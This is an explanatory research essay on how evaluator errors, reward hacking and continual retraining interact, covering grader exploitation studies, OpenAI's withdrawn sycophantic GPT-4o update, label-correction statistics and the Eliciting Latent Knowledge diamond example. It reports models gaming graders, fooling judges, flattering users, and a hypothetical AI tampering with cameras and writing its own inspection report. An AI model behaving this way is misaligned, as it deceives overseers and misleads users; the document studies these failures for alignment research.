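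The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was more vulnerable. On the mixture of easier and harder medical questions, training lowered its score with seven of the eleven graders that had results. When LFM2 24B was the grader, the model's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens (words or parts of words) to about one. The title's conclusion therefore holds for well-chosen graders, but not for cheap graders in general.

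These findings are compatible with the collapse in the arithmetic experiment. A grader can misjudge many criteria and still rank answers to the same question well, especially if some errors cancel when the scores are added. Plesner and colleagues did not classify the errors or test for exploitable ones. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers the models gave after training.

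Their runs may also have been too short to reveal an exploit. They evaluated models after about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on legal and financial ones. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in graders, and models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps, though the training setups differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

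Another limitation is that success meant approval by stronger model judges, which Plesner and colleagues say is not the same as correctness. All three judges agreed on only 81.5% of criteria in one sample. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, which is encouraging, but the test was small. If the cheap grader and the stronger judges overrate the same kind of answer, training can raise the reported score without making the answers more accurate.

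On legal and financial questions, average answer length rose from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off. The longer answers may include more useful detail, or they may satisfy more criteria just by saying more, and the data don't show which. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model that was trained with a reasoning grader and learned to fool the separate judge that researchers used as their standard.

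### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User ratings can favour the wrong behaviour in a deployed system, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An update that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

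According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

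When two signals are combined, changing their weights can abruptly change which response is preferred. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings average 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 40% of the weight, the honest response scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. At 70%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it named changes to memory and fresher data as other possible contributors, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

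Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but that test relied on their ratings, preferences and usage, so it could share the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called that decision wrong.

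Users also helped reveal the problem. After release, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and the feedback they gave, and within two days it concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The ratings that made flattery look desirable were only one source of information about what users wanted.

This case shows that graders' preferences can shift a deployed model away from what its designer intended, and that tests based on similar preferences can miss the shift. It does not show where repeated training would have settled, because OpenAI withdrew the model after a few days and did not report a series of updates trained on ratings of the sycophantic version. Further updates might have made the model more flattering, left it unchanged, or made it less flattering if users grew tired of the flattery. Only another round of training on new ratings of that model could have shown whether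 it was near a recorded stable point.

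## Correcting the labels with a small checked sample

A few target labels can reveal a systematic error that the recorded labels alone would not show. If a garage manager times 100 overhauls with a stopwatch and finds that the foreman's sheets for those jobs average 0.6 hours too high, the manager can subtract 0.6 hours from the average of all the sheets.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this idea into a general method. They wrote it for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and few measurements, but an evaluator's recorded labels can take the place of the predictions. Suppose N cases have only a recorded label ŷ, and n checked cases also have a target label y. The estimate of the average target label is

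(average of ŷ over the N cases) − (average of ŷ − y over the n checked cases)

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Its variance is

Var(ŷ − y)/n + Var(ŷ)/N

When N is much larger than n, the first term dominates. Precision then depends on how much the evaluator's errors vary, not on how large they are, so a single check would be enough to correct for a foreman who added exactly 0.6 hours to every job.

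The estimate is unbiased if the checked cases are a random draw from the same population as the others, the evaluator labels both in the same way, and the checkers' labels are correct. A foreman who knew which jobs the manager would time might fill in those sheets more carefully, and the correction would then be too small. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at every sample size if the two samples are independent.

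The bank clerks miss 40% of defaults, so if 10% of borrowers default, the records show 6%. With 1,000 checked loans and a very large file, the corrected default rate has a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the checked loans alone. To make this correction, the bank needs to know only the average difference between recorded and target labels, not the clerks' flip rates.

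Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data for which they had the true answers. Treating predictions as measurements gave intervals that missed the true value in every application. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, their method needed 189 human labels, compared with 449 without the predictions. The reduction was smaller in a health insurance analysis, from 6,653 labels to 5,569.

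### When the recorded labels are worth using

Suppose the foreman's errors average 0.6 hours and have a standard deviation of 2 hours. With 100 checked jobs, the estimate of his bias has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 hours. If true times have a standard deviation of 5 hours, the manager would need 625 stopwatch times to reach the same precision without the sheets. If that standard deviation is only 2 hours, 100 stopwatch times give the same precision without the sheets.

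*PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the corrected interval wider than one from the checked labels alone. It therefore multiplies the recorded labels in both averages by a weight λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0, only the checked labels count. When times and errors both vary by 2 hours and are unrelated, the best weight is one half and the standard error falls to 0.14 hours.

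### Correcting every refit

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, carry the method into refitting. In each round, they draw a large sample and a small checked sample from the population that the current model has produced. The next model minimizes

(λ/N) Σ ℓ(x, ŷ; θ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(x, y; θ) − λℓ(x, ŷ; θ)]

Here ℓ is the loss, the first sum covers the large sample, and the second covers the checked one. For the garage's single number, with squared loss and λ = 1, the formula reduces to the manager's subtraction. In a model with features, it also corrects errors that vary with those features. If a bank's model has a separate coefficient for each branch, a branch that misses defaults gets its own correction, as long as the checked sample contains enough of its loans.

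Li and colleagues compare each refitted model with the one that unlimited target labels would have produced by that round. They prove that, as the checked samples grow, the difference approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. This gives a confidence region for the current round's model. To cover the target stable point as well, they widen the region by

2B(εβ/γ)ᵗ

where t is the number of refits and B is a limit on the size of both the starting model and the stable point. If the garage knows that both are below 20 hours, the extra margin after ten refits is 40 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 15 seconds.

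The region's width depends on how strongly the model affects the data, which a designer usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues propose deploying slightly altered models to find out, for example by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. These deployments require work beyond the checks themselves.

The method was tested on a simulated regression with two coefficients, 2,000 machine-labelled cases per round, and labels that were 0.2 too low on average. Over 1,000 trials, the share of regions that contained the right model approached the intended 90% as the number of checked cases grew. Choosing λ from the data gave the narrowest regions. The simulation tested the correction of a constant bias, but its feedback was very weak (ε was about 0.02), so an error in one round hardly affected the next.

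In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), an extended version of the same work, Gao, Wen and colleagues study stronger feedback. An estimation error changes the deployed model, which changes the next round's data, so some of the error carries over to the next model. After 20 refits in a lending simulation with strong feedback and correct labels, they computed 95% intervals for the stable point. Intervals that allowed for carried-over error contained the stable point 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for intervals that ignored this error. In three settings with weaker feedback, including one where a language model learned when to spend longer on a question, carried-over error made little difference.

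### Fresh checks or one reused sample

In the garage, with ε = 0.4, the target stable point is 10 hours and the foreman's constant bias moves the quote to 11. Suppose the manager checks 100 new jobs every quarter and there are enough job sheets that their average has almost no sampling error. Each refit then adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 hours, and passes on 0.4 times the old error. The variance v of the quote settles where

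v = 0.4²v + 0.2²

so the standard deviation is 0.2/√(1 − 0.16), or about 0.22 hours. The quote keeps moving from quarter to quarter, but it is centred on 10.

If the manager checks 100 jobs once and reuses the result, the error in that estimate is the same every quarter. The error acts like a small constant bias, which feedback multiplies by 1/(1 − 0.4), so the quote settles at a fixed distance from 10, typically 0.33 hours. Stronger feedback widens the gap between the two approaches.

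| Correction | Typical distance from target stable point, ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| One sample of 100, reused | 0.33 | 2 |
| New sample of 100 every quarter | 0.22 | 0.46 |

To match the precision of new quarterly samples, a reused sample must be (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as large, which is 233 jobs at ε = 0.4 and 1,900 at ε = 0.9. If the foreman's bias never changes, a single large sample can require far fewer checks in the long run. The manager could also pool all the quarterly checks so far. After ten quarters there would be 1,000 checks, and the standard error of the estimated bias would be 0.06 hours.

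### How a check goes stale

Reusing or pooling checks is risky when the evaluator relies on the model, because his error changes with every refit. In the earlier example, where the foreman gives the quote a weight of a = 0.9, the uncorrected quote settles at 20.

The manager checks him while the quote is 8 hours. Jobs take 9.2 hours on average, but the sheets average 8.72, so he seems to record 0.48 hours too little. If the manager then adds 0.48 hours every quarter, the quote settles at 28 hours, which is worse than with no correction. If the manager instead checks when the quote is 11 hours, the sheets are 1.14 hours too high, and subtracting this every quarter brings the quote down to 1 hour.

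A new check each quarter avoids this, because it measures the foreman's error at the current quote. Subtracting that error leaves the true average, 6 + 0.4θ, whatever the value of a. The correction also restores faster convergence, with each refit multiplying the remaining distance by 0.4 instead of 0.94. However, the sheets save little work. The standard deviation of their errors is 90% of that of the true times, so the simple correction needs 81% as many checks as using stopwatch times alone.

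Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a reused correction can fail with language models. He compared how accurately Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, using a third model as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of measured error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at recognizing Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not fit both models.

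Checking each model separately put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction can remain valid on new data under an assumption about the judge that the paper describes as mild and realistic. According to Fiedler, the assumption is that the verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. His biology results are a clear counterexample. He compared two different models, not successive versions of one, but each refit also produces a new model, whose mistakes may be easier or harder for the judge to recognize.

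### Which cases to check, and what checkers should see

A checked sample must cover everyone the model affects. Suppose the bank that records every blocked application as fraud receives 1,000 applications. It blocks 100, 60 of them honest, and labels the other 900 correctly. A check of only the accepted applications would find no errors, although the records overstate the fraud rate by 6 percentage points. A random check of 100 of the 1,000 applications would include about 10 blocked ones and find about 6 wrong labels.

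The bank could check blocked applications more often, as long as it weights each checked application by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If it investigates half of the blocked applications and 5% of the others, each checked application counts as 2 cases if it was blocked and 20 if it wasn't. Those 95 checks would find about 30 wrong labels. A lender can include rejected applicants in its checked sample only by accepting some at random.

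A check limited to surprising labels would tend to miss those that a hospital's false alarms have flipped, because they agree with the model.

Checkers shouldn't see the model's output, because it might influence them as it does the evaluator. Suppose the quote and the sheets both show 20 hours, while jobs actually take 14. A checker who estimates the times from memory and moves the estimate halfway toward the quote would report 17, and find only half of the six-hour error. Seeing the recorded label could have the same effect.

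### Errors that checkers share with the evaluator

Suppose the garage's manual counts 12 minutes of moving cars as part of an overhaul, and the checkers follow it, but the manager wants to exclude this time. The foreman's sheets are 0.6 hours too high and the checkers' times are 0.2 hours too high, so the comparison shows a bias of only 0.4 hours. No correction removes the remaining 0.2 hours, and feedback increases them to a displacement of 0.33 hours. If the checkers also see the quote and shift their times halfway toward it, the displacement doubles to 0.67 hours.

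The confidence interval does not reveal this error, because it measures only chance variation in the sample. With 100 checks per quarter, a 95% interval for the stable point would extend about 0.43 hours on either side of the estimate and would contain the target stable point 67% of the time. More checks would make the manager more confident in the wrong value, because the interval narrows around it. The interval would contain the target 14% of the time with 400 checks and almost never with 10,000.

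*AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, states that shared errors limit every test that uses human annotations as its reference. When its simulated humans and model had the same bias, the test's pass rates matched those in the basic simulation and so did not reveal the bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates, when measured against fallible human labels, describe its agreement with the humans rather than its accuracy. A designer can correct for this if the human error rates are known and the judge and humans make mistakes independently, but shared errors violate the second condition.

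Using a language model as the checker carries the same risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. The judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the bias. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. Four independent approvals multiply the odds that a label is correct by 81. But if all the reviewers favour long answers, they might also approve 90% of the wrong labels that favour a long answer. For such labels, four approvals leave the odds unchanged.

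Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their alternative tracks both the possibility that the label is correct and the possibility that a shared bias supports it. It can then collect a new label instead of another verdict on the old one, which under some conditions distinguishes the two possibilities. For its decisions to be optimal, the effect of each bias on the reviewers' judgments must be known.

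### When no target label arrives in time

Some outcomes become known only after several refits. A loan officer may record a loan as a default after three missed payments, and the bank may learn two years later that the borrower repaid in full. Delayed outcomes can still reveal a constant bias. If a foreman always adds 0.6 hours, an old measurement reveals that error as well as a new one does.

Delay can make the correction unstable when the evaluator relies on the model. At a = 0.9, if the manager subtracts the error measured one or two quarters earlier, the quote swings above and below 10 but eventually settles at 10. With a delay of three quarters, the swings grow. We also can't learn by waiting whether a patient who died after a false alarm would have survived without it.

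Comparing independent evaluators gives an answer sooner. If two evaluators disagree on 18% of yes-or-no labels, at least one of them is wrong on 9% or more. If their errors are random, independent and equally common, each is wrong on 10%. But they may both be wrong on many other labels, which the comparison cannot detect. In the garage, a second clerk whose sheets average 0.4 hours less than the foreman's might be exactly right or still 0.2 hours too high.

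A manager can also measure leaning without any target labels. After the mechanics finish, the manager could add one hour to the quote printed on a random half of the sheets. The foreman's entries on those sheets would be 0.9 hours higher on average, which reveals a. This test would not detect the 0.6 hours, because he adds them to every sheet.

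## Whether continual retraining answers Goodhart's law when evaluators err

Checking labels takes time and money, so a designer might hope that the new labels from each round of refitting will correct a model without any checks. This hope underlies a common reply to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. In colonial Hanoi, for example, French officials paid a bounty for each rat tail because a tail normally meant a dead rat. Rat catchers began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed.

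AI developers run the same risk when they train a system on a proxy, a score that usually correlates with what they want but can stop doing so. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a boat-racing system that earns rewards for hitting green blocks along the course and learns to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but by people's standards the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people.

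### A proxy that keeps up with the system

The argument for continual retraining is that Goodhart's law causes failures when the proxy is left unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies the conditions under which endlessly optimizing an incomplete proxy makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, and shows that updating the proxy over time can improve the outcome. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how developers apply this idea to language models. The developers repeatedly collect people's preferences on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, aiming to "iteratively close the gap between proxy and true reward".

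Suppose a news app has 100 slots a day for entertainment and news. Its designer values a feed at the square root of the number of entertainment slots plus the square root of the number of news slots. The best feed has 50 of each and is worth 14.1. Early feeds all have 20 news slots and differ only in their amount of entertainment, so a proxy fitted to ratings of these feeds captures only the benefit of more entertainment. As the app optimizes this proxy, entertainment first rises from 20 slots to 80, and the feed's value rises from 8.9 to 13.4. Then entertainment replaces the 20 news slots, and the value falls to 10.

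If raters share the designer's standards, new ratings solve this problem. The raters mark down the feeds without news, the next proxy gives weight to news, and the app moves toward 50 slots of each. But raters who see one item at a time might never notice that the news has gone. They would rate the all-entertainment feed above the balanced one, and each new batch of ratings would reinforce the mistake. New labels can therefore correct a proxy whose data did not cover the system's current behaviour, but not one that is wrong because the evaluators misjudge that behaviour.

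Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the first kind of correction in an experiment where a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They trained a much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on the large model's preferences, and trained a language model against the small one. They did this for four rounds, with new preferences on 1,000 instructions each time. In the first round, the true score (from the large reward model) fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, versions that restarted the language model from its original state each round kept a positive true score even that far away. The best version also trained the small reward model on the preferences from all rounds.

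Improvements slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. New labels did not always undo earlier damage. When the researchers continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting, the model could not recover from overoptimization in the second round, and its average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth.

The experiment is good evidence that new labels help when the data have shifted. It can't show what happens when evaluators err, because the large reward model supplied both the labels and the final score. If that model overrated long answers, Wolf and colleagues would have counted longer answers as an improvement.

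### What online training guarantees

Alignment researchers have given the reply a more exact form for what they call the low-stakes setting. In this setting, no small number of decisions matters much, and developers can retrain the system before bad decisions add up. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before training on new data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what its designers want, to grow no faster than

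ρk√T

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to ρk/√T. With ρ = k = 1 and a constant of 1 in the bound, it is at most 0.01 after 10,000 decisions and 0.001 after a million. The system may behave badly whenever the data change, but it adapts, and the shortfall while it adapts becomes negligible when averaged over all decisions. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. For neural networks, such a bound is plausible but unproven.

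Even the most careful version of the argument assumes a good evaluator, so that developers can train on the true value of each output. Its proponents acknowledge this. They set aside the problem of changing data to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. They also warn that low stakes do not guarantee safety. If people can't understand what a system is doing, the situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, and retraining on people's approval would not reverse them.

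### Predicting the evaluator or reporting the truth

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why a capable model might learn an evaluator's mistakes even if it contains the information needed to avoid them. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but their videos would still look good. To predict such a video correctly, the system probably represents the tampering somewhere.

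The designers try to extract this information by training a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People watch the videos and supply the training answers. A reporter could do well in training either by translating the system's information about the diamond or by predicting what a person would say after watching the video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the first kind of reporter the direct translator and the second the human simulator.

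Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, all in cases of hidden tampering. As in the lending example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer. A direct translator does best by giving every true answer a probability of 98%, for an average loss of about 0.098. A human simulator that recognizes the 20 cases can predict every recorded answer, so its loss is close to zero. Training that minimizes the loss therefore favours the simulator.

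If the 20 mistakes were random slips, neither reporter could predict them, and both would have a loss of 0.098. This supports the optimists' reply that random errors average out. A model gains from imitating the evaluator's errors only if it can predict when they will occur.

Additional labels can make predictable errors more harmful. Suppose the training method favors the direct translator strongly enough to outweigh a total loss advantage of 500 for the simulator. With 1,000 questions, the simulator's advantage is only 98, so training selects the translator. At the same error rate, 10,000 questions raise that advantage to 980, and training selects the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give stricter figures. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, the tolerable error rate is well below 1 in 10,000. If training takes a billion labels, the rate may have to be as low as one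 in a billion. A developer who retrains indefinitely on all past labels moves toward the more demanding case.

Their main concern, however, is that training could produce either reporter even if people make no mistakes on the training questions, because the two would then have the same loss. The simulator would give wrong answers only later, when the system found a plan that fooled people.

The argument assumes that the model represents the truth in a form that a reporter could translate, that it can predict people's answers, including their mistakes, and that training finds the reporter with the lower loss. Critics of this kind of argument object that training adjusts an existing model step by step rather than comparing all possible models, so it may never reach the simulator. The arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues gives this objection some support, because a model that never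 wrote "python" never learned that the grader would reward it.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. They do not claim that training will probably produce the simulator. A simple model can copy an evaluator's mistakes without being able to simulate the evaluator. The garage's quote included the foreman's extra 36 minutes just because the average on his sheets included them.

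### When a small error stays small

Optimists can also accept that evaluators err but argue that the harm will be limited, which is often true for predictive models. If the evaluator's errors are small for every model that refitting produces, and the feedback is not too strong, the bound κ/(1 − η) from the garage example guarantees that the model ends close to the target stable point.

Systems that maximize a score may have a different kind of protection, because many things that people value occur together. For instance, it would be hard for a news app to hold readers' attention for long with articles that nobody enjoys. A system of limited ability may therefore be unable to raise a slightly wrong score without also doing much of what people want. This protection weakens as systems get better at finding ways to raise the score without doing what people want, so evaluators would have to improve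 at least as fast.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a slight error can cause severe failure. In its central example, the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for each delivery, which takes 1,000 minutes, and its evaluator mistakenly awards another 5 points for every minute with a full battery. Delivering earns 0.1 points per minute, while sitting at the charger earns 5. The robot that maximizes this score never delivers anything, and new scores from the same evaluator would still favour that behaviour.

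Developers often try to limit such failures with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much a model's answer probabilities differ from those of its starting version. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common extreme overratings are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are very rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best model reach arbitrarily high true value, but if they are heavy-tailed, the penalty does not solve the problem.

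Suppose the starting model gives a particular useless answer once in a million times, and the penalty has a strength of 1. If the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the evaluator overrates only one answer in a million by 4.75 points or more. Overrating the useless answer by 4.75 points makes it about 116 times as common relative to correctly rated answers, so it is still very rare. If the evaluator instead overrates it by 1,000 points, and no other answer scores nearly as high, the trained model gives that answer almost every time.

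### Errors that come to light later

Some labeling errors become apparent over time. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower has repaid, and OpenAI recognized within a few days that its sycophantic update was a mistake. Retraining on such outcomes can correct an evaluator's first judgment.

Continual retraining answers Goodhart's law only if people can see the consequence of a decision and trace it to that decision. When a patient dies after a false alarm, the outcome seems to confirm the alarm. Christiano and colleagues point out that people can tell a day later whether they have eaten or been shot, but may not be able to tell whether they have been subtly manipulated. If an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, an inspector could check that the diamond is still there, but a sufficiently capable system might stop the inspector and write the report itself.

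Waiting for consequences also slows learning. In the low-stakes bound, k must include the time a correct label takes to arrive. With the same constants as before, raising k from 1 to 100 increases the number of decisions needed to guarantee an average shortfall of 0.01 from 10,000 to 100 million. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual number may be much lower. But the system makes many decisions in the meantime, and the low-stakes setting assumes that none of them does lasting damage.

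### Evaluators who get help from AI

Evaluators might improve along with the systems they judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer could be wrong. The person withdraws any answer they now doubt, and training uses only the answers they are still confident in.

Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong. The critic leads them to withdraw 99 of the wrong answers and 2,000 of the correct ones. Of the 7,901 answers that remain, only one is wrong, so the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.013%. But these answers cover only questions that people can settle with the critic's help, just as a lender's records cover only accepted applicants. The critic must also be honest. Christiano and colleagues concede that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person doubt any answer.

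Christiano and colleagues then consider a case in which AI assistants honestly teach people whatever the assistants can discover, and people use this knowledge to label harder cases. Even with this much stronger help, the guarding system might still rely on facts that nobody has explained, because training a network to predict may take less computation than producing explanations that people understand. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues do not prove that this obstacle will arise.

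Experiments with model graders partly support the optimists. In the medical model training that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak grader's approvals became less reliable over time, while a strong grader's showed no such trend. But more capable graders made little difference on the hardest problems in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Neither experiment measured how well people judge with AI assistance, so both are only indirect evidence about assisted evaluators.

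### Students that outperform their teachers

A model may also learn something better than its labels. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model (the student) is trained on labels from a weaker one (the teacher). *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that in early research, including work by Burns and colleagues from 2023, students could surpass their teachers but still did worse than models trained on correct labels.

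*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a weak model learned from 5,000 correctly labelled cases and then labelled new cases to train a stronger network. With 75 of these labels, the student matched all of them but did only about as well as its teacher on new cases. With 2,000, it eventually did better than the teacher. More labels from a fallible teacher helped here, whereas they favoured the human simulator in the diamond example.

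Suppose every overhaul at the garage takes exactly 10 hours, whatever the quote. The foreman's entries are 0.6 hours too high on average, and his random errors have a standard deviation of 2 hours. The average squared error of his entries is 0.6² + 2² = 4.36. A quote fitted to thousands of entries is about 10.6 hours, with a squared error of only about 0.36. The quote is much more accurate than the labels because a single number can't reproduce the random errors, but it keeps the entire systematic error of 0.6 hours.

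The improvement of 4 equals the average squared gap between the quote and the entries. *Trust Functions* notes that earlier work likewise describes the student's gain in terms of its misfit with the teacher's labels. A more flexible model can fit more of the teacher's errors, especially those that depend on the type of case, so it may gain less. Developers sometimes limit this fitting by training the student only briefly on the teacher's labels, so it keeps more of what it learned before.

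*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its regression setting, this approach does not generally lead to the truth, however much data the student gets. The student in effect mixes its earlier predictions with the teacher's labels, and both are biased. Suppose the correct answer is 10 hours. If the student first predicts 9 and the teacher's label is 11, equal weights give 10, but a designer would need to know the answer to choose those weights. If the prediction is 11 and the label is 12, no mixture gives 10 because both are too high.

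Changing data make the problem worse. *Trust Functions* reports that confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student's learning when the data differ from its earlier training data, as they may after each deployment. It also cites evidence that a model's internal states can reflect whether an answer is correct even when its final output is wrong. This makes it more plausible that a direct translator exists, but developers would still need a way to find it without relying on the evaluator's mistaken labels.

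### How accurate the evaluators must be

The low-stakes argument can be extended to fallible evaluators with a short calculation. Let the error on an output be its recorded score minus its true value, averaged over chance. Compare the system with one that does what its designers want:

true shortfall = recorded shortfall + (error on the system's outputs − error on the desired outputs)

If the bound holds for recorded scores, retraining prevents the average recorded shortfall from staying above zero, but it does not reduce the difference in brackets. Continual retraining therefore answers Goodhart's law only if evaluators do not substantially overrate what the system does compared with what it should have done.

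Evaluators can meet this condition without being very accurate. They may make random mistakes, or score everything three points too low, because equal errors on both outputs cancel. They may also badly misjudge outputs that neither system would produce. The remaining errors need not be zero, and how much they matter depends on the task. For example, the news app's raters might notice news but give it less weight than the designer does.

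| Raters' weight on news (designer's = 1) | Entertainment and news slots | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 10.00 |
| 0.25 | 94 and 6 | 12.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 and 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.8 | 61 and 39 | 14.06 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 14.14 |

When raters give news only half its proper weight, the resulting feed is worth about 5% less to the designer than the best feed, and when they ignore news, it is worth 29% less. Moderate errors do little harm in the app because feeds close to the best one are almost as good. Small errors can do more harm in the delivery robot's task, where a small reward for a full battery makes the robot stop delivering.

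A predictive model needs labels whose average error is small for each kind of case, and the stronger the feedback, the smaller that error must be. A garage that wants its quote to settle within half an hour of the target can accept a constant bias of 18 minutes in its labels at ε = 0.4, but only 3 minutes at ε = 0.9.

The designer can't tell from the app's ratings whether its raters meet the condition, but could find out by scoring a small sample of complete feeds. The sample would have to include some feeds with more news than the app currently shows, because the condition also depends on how raters judge the feeds the app should have produced.
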